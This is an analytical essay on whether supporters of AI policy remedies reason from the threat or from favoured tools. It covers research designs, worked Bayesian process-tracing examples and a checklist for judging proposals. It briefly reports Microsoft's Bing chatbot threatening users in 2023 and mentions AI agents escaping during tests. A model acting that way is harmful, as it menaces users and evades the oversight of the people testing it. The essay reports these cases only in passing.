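Social Change Lab, a British group that studies protest movements, tested whether people's willingness to act depends on which AI harm they read about. It published the results of its randomised trial of 3,467 British adults in March 2026. On an index of willingness to act, environmental harm scored highest at 100, job loss scored 58, damage to relationships 38, and human extinction lowest at 14. More than a quarter of the participants signed a real petition for AI regulation.

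The trial measured how much people would do, not which remedy they would choose. The petition asked for regulation whichever harm people had read about, so a person worried about water and a person worried about extinction could only sign or refuse the same demand. Extinction may have scored low because people don't see what they could do about it, whereas they can object to a data centre at a council meeting. The low score doesn't mean that they consider extinction unlikely or unimportant.

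The researchers designed the trial to help campaigners. The project's funding proposal, Manifund's *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, promised to identify messages that would make people more likely to act. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) similarly recommends talking about jobs, relationships and mental health, partly because warnings of extinction haven't produced a lasting movement. It also argues for policies to reduce the risk of extinction.

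A campaigner who followed this advice could start from the risk of extinction, conclude that the government should regulate the largest AI models, and then argue for regulation by talking about children and chatbots. The campaigner would have reasoned from the problem to the remedy, but the public would hear about a problem chosen to win support for that remedy. Parents who signed a petition to protect their children might then get a law that applied only to the largest training runs and didn't cover chatbots.

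## How researchers could test the claim

The surveys and experiments so far can't show how supporters of a particular AI proposal arrived at it. To find out, researchers need observations that would differ depending on whether the problem-first or solution-first account is true.

| What to observe | Problem-first prediction | Solution-first prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Supporters work out how the harm would happen before settling on the remedy | Supporters have the remedy before they describe the harm |
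| Reuse across problems | They propose different remedies for problems that work differently | They propose the same remedy for unrelated problems |
| New evidence about the danger | They change or drop the remedy if the harm would happen differently | They keep the remedy and find another reason for it |
| Changed interests | They keep the remedy if only their income or business has changed | They change it when it no longer suits them |
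| Alternatives considered | They compare it with the obvious alternatives | They leave out alternatives or mention only weak ones |
| Costly support | They accept a loss if the remedy still reduces the danger | They drop the remedy once it costs more than they gain |

The predictions about interests and costs work best for people who profit from a remedy or make their living from it. Someone who has long believed in a remedy may accept a loss as readily as someone who reasoned from the threat. Researchers can better tell these two apart by looking at what they propose for unrelated problems and how they respond to new evidence about AI.

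Some observations can count against the solution-first account. Piross points out that an instrument constituency would be expected to neglect alternatives, so a detailed discussion of other reasonable solutions is evidence against there being one. It is also evidence against one if supporters never attach their instrument to a new problem, even as the public agenda changes over a long period.

Many observations that people cite in arguments about AI policy fit both accounts, including a remedy's age and the fact that a report begins with the danger. Showing that supporters stand to gain also does little to distinguish the accounts, since a company can profit from a rule that works. Even a law passed soon after an accident fits both, because the accident is evidence of danger but also gives anyone with a bill ready a chance to pass it.

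### Weighing the clues in one case

Process tracing is a way of explaining a single case. The researcher lists rival explanations and asks how likely each clue would be if each explanation were true. The ratio of two of these probabilities, called the likelihood ratio, determines how far to shift the odds between the two explanations. *Explicit Bayesian analysis for process tracing* (Fairfield and Charman, 2017) gives step-by-step instructions.

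Suppose a consumer group is campaigning for licences for AI developers. A researcher initially thinks it equally likely that the group started from the remedy or from the danger, then finds two clues. Ten years earlier, the group campaigned for licences for payday lenders. More recently, a software company that provided a fifth of the group's budget withdrew its money in protest at the AI campaign, but the group kept campaigning.

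| Clue | Probability if solution-first | Probability if problem-first | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier advocacy for another problem | 0.8 | 0.3 | 2.67 |
| Keeping the remedy after it became costly | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.33 |

The researcher has to estimate how often the first clue, an earlier campaign on record, would appear if each explanation were true. Perhaps 80 out of 100 groups that began with the remedy would have such a record. Perhaps 30 out of 100 that began with the danger would also have one, because some would have learned about licences from earlier work. The researcher judges the second clue in the same way.

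Even odds are 1 to 1, so the new odds of solution-first are 1 × 2.67 × 0.33, or 0.89 to 1. Dividing 0.89 by 1.89 gives a probability of about 47 per cent. The two clues almost cancel out, so the researcher ends up close to the 50 per cent they started with.

The answer also depends heavily on the assumed numbers:

| Change to the assumptions | Probability of solution-first |
|---|---|
| None | 47% |
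| Earlier advocacy has probability 0.6 under problem-first, since many groups reuse what they know | 31% |
| Keeping the costly remedy has probability 0.5 under solution-first, since many groups believe in their remedies | 69% |
| Both of these changes | 53% |
| Starting odds of 2 to 1 for solution-first | 64% |
| Starting odds of 2 to 1 for problem-first | 31% |

All of these assumptions are defensible. For example, Béland and Howlett suggest that solutions may normally come before problems, and a reader they persuaded might well start with odds of 2 to 1.

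Fairfield and Charman recommend measuring evidence in decibels, as for sound, by taking ten times the base-10 logarithm of the likelihood ratio. On this scale the payday campaign counts 4.3 decibels for solution-first and the lost funding 4.8 decibels against it, a net half decibel against. They suggest about 30 decibels, or odds of 1,000 to 1, for decisive evidence. They also cite the statistician I. J. Good's view that people can't reliably judge differences smaller than one decibel. So the researcher shouldn't treat the difference between 47 and 50 per cent as meaningful.

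Researchers can easily make weak evidence look strong by counting the same clue several times. Suppose the payday campaign produced a newspaper article, a speech and a report. A researcher who counted each as a separate clue with a ratio of 2.67 would raise the probability of solution-first to 86 per cent. But anyone who has found the article should expect to find the speech and the report, whichever explanation is true. If, given the article, the speech and the report each have a probability of 0.95 under solution-first and 0.9 under problem-first, each has a ratio of only 1.06, and the final probability of solution-first is about 50 per cent.

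What people say about their own motives needs similar care. If the group's founder says in an interview that the campaign began with the danger, the researcher should treat only the fact that the founder said this as evidence, and ask how likely the founder would be to say it under each explanation. A founder who began with the remedy has good reason to say the same thing. If the probabilities are 0.8 under solution-first and 0.9 under problem-first, the statement lowers the probability of solution-first only from 47 to 44 per cent. An admission that the group had been looking for a new use for licences would be much more informative, because few founders would invent one.

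Fairfield and Charman applied the method to Chile's 2005 tax reform, using six pieces of evidence to compare four explanations. They warn that the numbers are partly arbitrary, but writing them down lets critics see where they disagree. In the invented case, two critics might find that they agree about the payday campaign and disagree only about how often groups give up a remedy they believe in. They could then study that question in other groups.

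### Separating threats from interests

One case will rarely contain enough clues, so researchers also need to compare many organisations. They could do this with an event study, which measures what changes after a dated event. The data could be consultation responses, testimony and policy papers from 100 organisations over several years, scored for which remedy each organisation wanted and how strict that remedy was.

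Researchers could look for events that changed either the danger or an organisation's interests, but not both. The danger would change if a government laboratory found that AI models give much less help with biological weapons than people feared. An organisation's interests would change if a campaign group lost its main donor, or if a company sold the division that a proposed rule would affect. OpenAI's shift in September 2026 would be a poor choice because the danger and the company's finances were changing at the same time.

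Reassuring news about a threat is especially useful for testing the claim. After an alarming incident, an organisation may ask for more regulation because the danger has grown or because politicians are finally listening. Good news about biological weapons, for example, doesn't create that political opportunity. The problem-first account predicts that organisations will lose interest in remedies for that danger after the good news, while their support for other remedies stays about the same. If the solution-first account is right, they should keep the remedy and justify it by a different danger.

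To study interests, researchers would compare organisations affected by an event with similar ones that weren't. Suppose 20 groups lose funding from a donor, and the average strictness of their proposals falls from 3.6 to 2.9 on a five-point scale, while the average for 80 unaffected groups falls from 3.5 to 3.4. The extra fall of 0.6 points would be evidence for the solution-first account, since the problem-first account predicts little or no difference.

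The main weakness is that such clean events are rare, and some only look clean. For instance, the donor may have withdrawn its money after hearing that the groups were about to change their position, in which case the change of position would have caused the loss of funding.

### Following the same people over time

Researchers could run a panel survey, putting the same questions to the same 1,500 people who work on AI policy every six months for three years. At the start, they would record each person's profession, employer, politics and preferred remedies for older problems such as climate change. In every round they would ask how likely particular harms are, how each would happen, and how strongly the person supports each AI remedy.

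Researchers could then calculate how much of the variation in support each set of answers explains. Suppose background alone explains 30 per cent, threat beliefs alone explain 25 per cent, and the two together explain 40 per cent. Threat beliefs then add 10 points to what background explains, and background adds 15 points to what threat beliefs explain. The remaining 15 points could be attributed to either, because people with similar backgrounds tend to have similar threat beliefs.

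If the problem-first account is right, threat beliefs should explain much of the variation in which proposals people support, even among people with the same background. Under the solution-first account, background should explain much of it, especially what people wanted before they thought about AI. But a single survey can't separate the effects of background and threat beliefs where the two overlap, so researchers would also have to track changes over time. For example, if someone became more worried about engineered viruses in spring and supported compulsory biological testing by autumn, that would suggest the problem-first account, whereas support that came before the worry would suggest the solution-first one.

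The main weakness is that people's beliefs about AI are much harder to measure than their backgrounds. Someone can report their profession exactly but may give a different probability of catastrophe from one week to the next. Such errors would make threat beliefs seem less important than they are and unfairly favour the solution-first account. People may also change their minds too little for researchers to see the order of events, as the Forecasting Research Institute's project suggests.

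### Giving different specialists the same threat

An experiment could test more directly whether people derive remedies from threats. Researchers would recruit 100 specialists from each of four fields, namely arms control, competition law, labour economics and computer security. Half of each group, chosen at random, would read about one AI threat, such as criminals misusing a stolen model, and the other half would read about another, such as a company losing control of a new system. Each specialist would write down the remedy they think best before seeing anyone else's suggestions.

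If the problem-first account is right, the remedies should differ mainly between the threats, and specialists from all four fields should give similar answers to the same threat. If the solution-first account is right, the remedies should differ mainly between the fields, with arms control specialists, for example, recommending inspection for both threats. The researchers could then add a fact that makes the first answer useless, for example that the stolen model is already on thousands of personal computers. Specialists who reason from the threat should then change their remedy.

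If 30 per cent of one group and 50 per cent of another would choose a remedy, researchers need about 93 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. With 400 specialists, this experiment could compare any two fields, or the two threats, but couldn't reliably show whether one field responds differently to one of the threats.

A difference between fields would be hard to interpret. The competition lawyers may recommend breaking up companies because they know it works, or because it is the remedy they know how to carry out. Researchers could ask each specialist to rate the other groups' proposals without telling them who wrote each one. If the lawyers preferred the security experts' remedy, their first answer probably reflected the limits of their knowledge rather than a commitment. The main weakness would remain, which is that survey respondents have less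 at stake than people whose careers depend on a remedy.

### Tracing the text of proposals

Researchers can also search older documents for the wording of new proposals. *Text as Policy* (Linder, Desmarais and colleagues, 2018) compared about 500,000 bills from US state legislatures with an algorithm that biologists had used to match genetic sequences. The algorithm adds points for words that match in the same order and subtracts points for mismatches and gaps. It can therefore match Alaska's and North Carolina's bills for a "compact for a balanced budget" even though the two states label their sections differently. As a check, Linder and colleagues showed that bills a national association of legislatures had already classified as covering the same policy shared a lot of text.

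Others have used similar methods to look for the influence of lobbyists. Medical Xpress (2016) reported on a project that compared state bills with more than 1,800 model bills, which interest groups write for legislators to copy. The project found matches for 360 of them. *Capturing Business Power Across the States with Text Reuse* uses nearly 1,000 leaked proposals from a business lobbying group and all the state legislation introduced or enacted between 1995 and 2013.

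One study of this kind already covers AI, though it concerns schools rather than catastrophic risks. In *U.S. State Guidance on AI in K-12 Education*, Memon, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) examined guidance from 35 states and Puerto Rico. Wyoming had copied a template from TeachAI, a non-profit, word for word, and West Virginia and Utah had adapted it. The researchers found 6,239 ten-word phrases shared across the documents. They also found text-matching useful for detecting borrowing that citations miss.

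Memon and colleagues also tested whether each state's guidance reflected its circumstances. States with more rural pupils were no more likely to mention rural or underserved pupils, and states with more English learners were no more likely to mention English learners. The exception was Native Americans, who made up a median of 10.3 per cent of pupils in states that addressed tribal communities and 0.4 per cent in the others. This suggests that most states didn't base their priorities on local needs, but 36 documents are too few to rule out modest differences.

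Copying alone isn't evidence for the solution-first account. Wyoming borrowed TeachAI's template, but TeachAI had written it for the same problem, AI in schools. A study of AI safety proposals would need to sort the documents they copied from by the problem each addressed, and record what the later drafters changed. If the problem-first account is right, most of the matching text should come from documents about similar dangers, and the drafters should have adapted the rules to the new threat. If the solution-first account is right, the matching text should often come from documents about other problems, with little changed except the definitions, as when senators extended their bill on digital platforms to AI.

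Shared text can also be misleading. The National Press Foundation's *How to Report on “Copycat Legislation,” from Abortion to Critical Race Theory* notes that most opioid bills contain the same standard definition of opioids, so researchers would first have to remove such routine passages. If they looked only for shared text, they would also miss old ideas expressed in new words. *Learning Bill Similarity with Annotated and Augmented Corpora of Bills* (2021) addresses this by training a model on 4,721 pairs of legislative texts that people had sorted into five classes of similarity. *Studying Lobby Influence in the European Parliament* (2023) similarly looks for agreement between lobbyists' position papers and politicians' speeches and amendments.

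Even a perfect search would show only where wording came from, not why someone chose it. The drafter may have compared ten remedies before copying one. Researchers also need to search widely. If they searched only the publications of an auditors' association, every audit proposal would seem to come from auditors. *Model Bills, State Imitation, and the Political Safeguards of Federalism* warns against claiming that special interests dominate legislation without comparing their influence with that of other sources.

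### Selection, motives and worldviews

Institutions choose people partly for their beliefs, which makes it hard to measure how much working there changes those beliefs. An arms control institute that hires people who support inspections will have many such employees even if working there changes nobody's mind. Researchers could compare applicants who narrowly got a job or fellowship with those who narrowly missed it. If the institute accepts 20 of 100 applicants, the five it ranked just above the cut-off should resemble the five just below. If only the first five later become more supportive of inspections, working there probably had an effect. Ten people are too few for a reliable answer, so the study would have to combine results from many institutes and years.

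Motives are harder to observe, so most of these designs test how people respond to a change instead. But a company that wants to look principled may keep a costly remedy for a year because it knows researchers and journalists are watching. Even early drafts and private messages could mislead, because the organisations that agree to share them may be the ones with the least to hide.

A single worldview can also produce both the fear and the remedy. In the hypothetical consumer group, for example, both might have come from a long-standing distrust of large companies. A study that leaves out this third explanation can produce badly distorted results.

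Suppose the researcher gives each of the three explanations the same starting probability. If the group's distrust explains both ideas, earlier advocacy and keeping the remedy despite a disadvantage might each have a probability of 0.7. Multiplying the two probabilities for each explanation gives 0.49 for the shared worldview, 0.18 for problem-first and 0.16 for solution-first. Dividing each by their total of 0.83 gives probabilities of about 59, 22 and 19 per cent. The two clues seemed not to distinguish between the first two explanations, but they favour the third, which the researcher hadn't considered. Fairfield and Charman therefore advise starting again whenever a new explanation turns up.

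An experiment could help distinguish a shared worldview from a standing solution. Researchers could tell some supporters of licences that a court had made licensing impossible, then ask how dangerous they think AI is. People who noticed the danger only because they liked the remedy should become less worried. People whose distrust of companies produced both ideas should stay worried and look for another way to restrain companies, such as breaking them up. People who reasoned from the danger should also stay worried, but choose whichever alternative best prevents the harm, even if it gives companies more power.

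### Choosing cases and setting the rules in advance

OpenAI and MIRI would be good cases for practising process tracing, because both changed their positions and left long public records. But they are famous partly for those changes, so researchers can't use them to estimate how common each pattern is. That estimate requires a sampling rule that doesn't depend on how interesting a case looks.

Researchers could list every organisation that proposed a remedy in an official consultation on advanced AI in the United States, Britain or the European Union between 2023 and 2026. They would sort the organisations by remedy and by type, such as companies, universities, campaign groups and trade associations, and choose ten at random from each combination. Five remedies and four types would give 200 cases. If half were solution-first, the margin of error would be about seven percentage points, and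 somewhat larger after adjusting for the true size of each group. The list should include proposals that their supporters later abandoned, since otherwise the study would cover only remedies that someone kept promoting. It would still miss organisations that lobby only in private.

The people who score the documents shouldn't know who wrote them or which result would support which account. One team could remove names and separate each threat analysis from its remedy. Another could then read each threat analysis beside five remedies and guess which one came from the same document. If they guessed right only about a fifth of the time, the threat analyses would do little to determine the remedies. Better guesses would show that the two fit, though a writer can also create that fit by describing the danger to suit the remedy.

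At least two people should score each document. In the study of school guidance, two researchers agreed on 86 per cent of their judgements, but some of the agreed entries were still wrong. A language model flagged 145 of these 1,080 entries, and the researchers accepted its correction in 60 cases. Language models could help score thousands of proposals, but *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* warns that their results vary with the model and the wording of the instructions. Researchers should therefore choose both before they start and check a random sample of the scores by hand.

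Finally, they should publish the results that would count against each account before collecting any data. Reasonable thresholds might be:

- **Against problem-first:** In the experiment, changing the threat alters the share of specialists choosing any remedy by less than 5 percentage points, while the difference between fields is more than 20. After reassuring evidence about a danger, fewer than one organisation in ten weakens or drops its remedy for that danger.
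- **Against solution-first:** Fewer than one organisation in five had supported its remedy for another problem before proposing it for AI. Large financial gains and losses leave organisations' proposals unchanged, and specialists from different fields mostly choose the same remedy for the same threat.

The exact numbers are open to argument, so believers in each account should settle them together before either side knows the results. They should also agree to report each remedy separately. If supporters had derived compute limits from the threat but attached basic income to it, averaging the two results would hide both findings.

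## Whether a remedy's origin counts against it

Suppose these tests showed that most supporters of basic income had wanted it long before they worried about AI. Basic income might still be the best answer to job losses. Rejecting it because of this finding would be an example of the genetic fallacy, the error of judging a claim by its origin instead of by the reasons for it.

Klement's *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?* (2002) gives the example of a politician who takes a position on gun control only because a study shows that voters would otherwise reject her. Her motive doesn't make the position wrong. It would be just as fallacious to conclude that she was right because her position had cost her donations. Likewise, when AI companies and campaigners accept a loss for their remedy, their sacrifice doesn't show that it would work.

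Many philosophers separate how someone arrives at a belief from how they justify it, a distinction that Hans Reichenbach made famous in 1938. In *The Value of Genetic Fallacies*, Ward (2010) accepts that criticising a belief's origin can be fallacious, but argues that it can still help an inquiry. For example, someone who learns that an AI audit rule came from banking knows to check which parts make sense only for banks.

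### The adviser who always says "license it"

A remedy's origin matters more when people have to take a recommendation on trust. Fallacy Files' *Genetic Fallacy* points out that a liar's argument may be sound even though his testimony deserves little credit. But few people can check every step of an argument about AI. A minister may follow the case for testing models and still have to take a specialist's word that the tests would detect a dangerous ability.

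Suppose the minister faces 100 AI threats, and licensing is the best remedy for 40 of them. The minister doesn't know which 40, and can consult three advisers. Ava always recommends licensing. Ben strongly prefers licensing, so he recommends it for all 40 threats it suits and for 48 of the other 60. Cara judges each threat separately and is right nine times out of ten.

| Adviser | Recommends licensing where it fits (40 threats) | Recommends licensing where it doesn't (60 threats) | Chance that it fits if the adviser recommends it | Chance that it fits if the adviser rejects it |
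|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ava | 40 | 60 | 40% | She never rejects it |
| Ben | 40 | 48 | 45% | 0% |
| Cara | 36 | 6 | 86% | 7% |

Before hearing any advice, the minister should think there is a 40 per cent chance that licensing suits a given threat. Ava's advice should not change that estimate, because she would have said the same thing whatever the threat. In the terms of process tracing, her advice has a likelihood ratio of 1. If supporters would have recommended a remedy whatever the threat, their recommendation is no evidence that it fits this one. That is the best reply to someone who dismisses all talk of origins as a fallacy.

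Asking more people like Ava doesn't help. The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) proves in *Experts* that a second expert's agreement with the first adds no evidence if it is equally likely whether the first is right or wrong. So if ten members of an instrument constituency all recommend its tool, their agreement may count for little more than one member's recommendation.

However, Ava's advice doesn't lower the chance below 40 per cent either. To treat it as evidence against licensing, the minister would need to know that Ava is more likely to recommend licensing where it doesn't fit than where it does, but she recommends it everywhere. Klement similarly argues that finding another cause for someone's belief can defeat an argument that relied on their believing it, but doesn't show that the belief is false.

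Ben's recommendation of licensing hardly changes the odds, but if he rejects it, the minister can rule it out, which Cara's rejection doesn't quite allow. Myers (1998), in *When biased advice is a good thing*, applies this idea to foreign policy, building on a 1985 model by Randall Calvert. A leader learns a lot when a biased adviser recommends against what the adviser usually favours. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute gave advice of this kind when it said that its own research programme had largely failed. That is strong evidence against relying on the research, but much weaker evidence that a worldwide halt would work.

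Real advisers rarely reveal how often they would recommend the same thing, so people have to estimate it from the advisers' interests and past advice. Interests can make a large difference. Alvin Goldman cites a 1999 study of published reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38 per cent of those funded by non-profits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 per cent of those funded by drug companies. The companies may have funded reports on more promising drugs, so the gap doesn't measure bias exactly. But it is large enough that a reader who knows only a report's conclusion should also want to know who paid for it.

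### Why people keep solutions ready

A government that relies on standing solutions isn't necessarily reasoning poorly, because starting afresh with every problem would take a great deal of work. In *The science of "muddling" through* (Lindblom, 1959), Charles Lindblom, an early critic of the problem-first tradition, imagined an official who tried to deal with inflation this way. The official would have to rank every relevant value, from full employment to the protection of small savings, and work out how much of one was worth how much of another. They would then have to compare every possible policy, including central control of all prices and the abolition of prices altogether.

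Lindblom thought this was feasible only for very simple problems. Texas Politics' *Theory and Reality in Public Policy Formation* explains that officials usually compare a few policies that differ only slightly from the ones already in force. This saves a lot of time. If a ministry has four analysts, and each needs three weeks to assess one remedy, they can compare four remedies in three weeks, but 40 would take them 30 weeks.

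A later assessment, *Incrementalism* (2015), found that Lindblom's criticism of comprehensive analysis had held up well. It treats his recommendation of small steps as a separate theory. That theory is harder to apply to AI, because small steps work best when officials can see a mistake and correct it before it does much harm, as when a town adjusts a parking charge every year. A government may get only one chance to stop an engineered virus.

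Old tools also have known faults. Tom Wheeler's agency had issued licences for decades, so he could describe how broadcasters got their licence conditions weakened. Nobody could give the same warning about a new institution. Specialists may also see a use for a tool that others would miss. A banking regulator might readily suggest making cloud companies check their customers' identities, which an AI scientist might never think of.

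A specialist can be worth listening to despite some bias. *The Choice of Political Advisors* (Migrow, Park and Squintani, 2025) models a leader who can consult an adviser with similar political views, a better-informed adviser with a stronger bias, or both. As the informed adviser's bias grows, the leader may stop consulting the like-minded one to keep the informed one truthful. The leader replaces the informed adviser only when the bias grows further.

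Milton Friedman gave the best-known defence of preparing solutions in advance. In a 1982 preface to *Capitalism and Freedom* (Friedman, 1962), he wrote that only a crisis produces real change, and that what people do then depends on "the ideas that are lying around". He thought his job was to keep alternatives alive until politicians needed them. In *Ideas Lying Around* (Pluralistic, 2023), Cory Doctorow calls Friedman a monster but says he was right about this, judging the claim apart from its source.

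Friedman's record suggests that having ideas ready isn't enough to get them adopted. His book listed 14 government activities he couldn't justify, and 20 years later only one of them, military conscription, had ended. He also said the crisis could be "actual or perceived". A prepared remedy is just as available when the danger is imaginary, so someone still has to check whether it fits the problem.

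*In Defense of Institutions as “Garbage Cans”*, by the political theorist Peter Levine, argues that listeners can do much of this checking. Levine accepts that people often favour a proposal for reasons they don't fully understand and look for arguments afterwards. But he cites psychological research suggesting that people are fairly good at judging other people's rationalisations. He concludes that an organisation may do well to have many advocates who are loyal to their own ideas and change their arguments as circumstances change. On mass transit, he cares less about why the advocates wanted subsidies than about whether the government should have paid those subsidies.

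Levine also argues that a programme's success always depends on the people who run it, so a committed advocate can make a proposal better by staying to carry it out. This is convincing for a school's community service project, one of his examples, but less so for a limit on computing power set too high to cover a dangerous model, since dedicated staff couldn't make up for that. His defence also requires advocates of different remedies to compete in front of people who can tell a good argument from a bad one.

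### When everyone brings the same tool

That competition is weakest where most of the experts already work on one tool. Piross warns that governments can end up with an oversupply of a policy instrument, because specialists who concentrate on improving it spend less time exploring alternatives. Suppose a government asks 20 specialists how to stop AI agents escaping during tests, and 18 of them are auditors. It may receive 18 sound proposals for audits and none for running the tests on computers with no network connection. Someone who read only one of the audit proposals wouldn't notice that anything was missing.

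A tool can also become harder to replace once people build databases, measurements and guidelines around it. If officials record how much computing power developers use but not how criminals misuse the models, they will probably write more about large models than about misuse in their next report. In the United States, road engineers and car manufacturers supported a fuel tax reserved for building roads. According to a study in Piross's review, presenting the tax as a technical matter helped entrench it.

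Supporters may also redefine the problem to suit the tool. Germany's "cluster policies" began as a way to develop regional economies, but their stated goal later became internationally competitive research. A tool can serve more than one goal, as Levine says, but a new goal should usually change the design. A government that wanted to help struggling regions would probably spread the money differently from one that wanted the best research. Researchers found that expert reports on Swedish health care promoted solutions such as "knowledge management" while leaving the problems vague. When the problem is vague, it is hard to show that a remedy has failed to solve it.

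Starting from the threat is no guarantee against a narrow search, as Lilienthal's "Single Solution for the Atom" shows.

### How much evidence to ask for

Refusing to support any remedy until it has been fully derived from the threat might prevent these mistakes, but critics of "evidence-based AI policy" would object that this could delay action until it was too late.

Supporters of the evidence-based approach include Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors, who argued in 2024 that policies that commit a government heavily should require strong evidence of the risks they address. Gavin Newsom, California's governor, gave a similar reason for vetoing SB 1047. Jacob Helberg, an adviser at a Stanford research centre, used the solution-first accusation as a reason not to act when he called action on AI discrimination "a solution in search of a problem".

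*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) replies that the available evidence is a biased sample of the dangers. Companies choose what to disclose, and Microsoft never published a report on why its Bing chatbot had threatened users in 2023. Some harms are also hard to measure, and a disaster may give little warning. The space shuttle Challenger had completed nine missions before it exploded. A government that waits for proof will therefore tend to neglect dangers that are secret, hard to measure or unprecedented.

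Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with their systems (for example, by banning a use), from process regulation, which governs how developers work (for example, by making them register models, document risks or report incidents). They accept that poor scientific understanding can be a reason to postpone substantive rules, but they consider it a reason to adopt process rules quickly, because those rules produce the missing evidence. They list 15 goals for process rules.

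Part of Casper and colleagues' case is about origins. They print three calls for more evidence without naming the sources and invite readers to guess them. One came from a doctor who testified about tobacco in 1965, one from an opponent of climate action in 1990, and one from members of Congress writing about AI in 2024. The resemblance is a good reason to be suspicious, but the tobacco industry's misuse of an argument doesn't make the argument wrong about AI. They also report that five of Bommasani's group had industry ties that their article didn't disclose. Those ties matter to a policymaker who takes the article on trust, but much less to one who can check its reasoning.

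They describe their own 15 goals as "risk-agnostic", meaning that they would recommend them whatever the danger turned out to be. This makes them sound like Ava, but their remedies address ignorance about AI's dangers, which an incident report can reduce whichever danger is real. They should still have to explain what a regulator would learn from each rule and which decision might change as a result, because a register of models that nobody consults would not improve policy.

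Casper and colleagues consider the cost of mistakenly including a company in a registration scheme practically negligible. That is reasonable for registration, but their list also includes independent risk assessments, which cost more and create work for an industry of assessors. They argue that such rules would lead to stricter ones only if the new evidence persuaded policymakers. This is fair if the evidence can also persuade policymakers to relax the rules.

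Requiring proponents to prove every step of a derivation would cause the same delay, since nobody can yet measure the risk of losing control of an AI system. But they can include uncertain steps if they state them openly, as Lilienthal's group did with its mistaken premise about denatured uranium. Writing down the supposed path to a harm and the point where a remedy would block it might take a few days, whereas gathering the evidence could take years.

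How much evidence to require depends on how much harm a mistake would do. A rough argument is enough for a government to introduce incident reporting, which it can cancel a year later if it proves useless. It should require much more evidence before banning a field of research for decades. MIRI's researchers would answer that waiting could also do irreversible harm, and if they are right about the danger, the case for acting early is strong. The disagreement is then about how likely the disaster is, and finding out who first proposed the ban can't settle that.

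### Questions to ask about a proposal

A reader can put these questions to a company, a campaigner or a professor without guessing at anyone's motives:

1. **How would the harm happen, and which step would the remedy stop?** If the supporters don't know, they should say which steps they are assuming.
2. **For which AI danger would they recommend something else?** Someone who can't name one is giving the same advice as Ava, so the reader has to judge the remedy entirely on its arguments.
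3. **What is the most obvious alternative, and why is it worse?** For audits of AI agents, it might be a test computer with no network connection.
4. **Where have people used this tool before, and how did it fail?** An old remedy should come with an answer. If it is new, the supporters should explain how they would notice a failure.
5. **What did they change to make it suit AI?** If they changed only the definitions, they should show that the old design still fits.
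6. **Who would carry it out, and what could they do in the first month?** Levine asks something similar about proposals in any organisation, because a good idea may need staff and money that nobody has.
7. **What finding would lead them to weaken or drop it, and could the government still undo it by then?** The harder a remedy is to reverse, the better the answers to the other questions should be.
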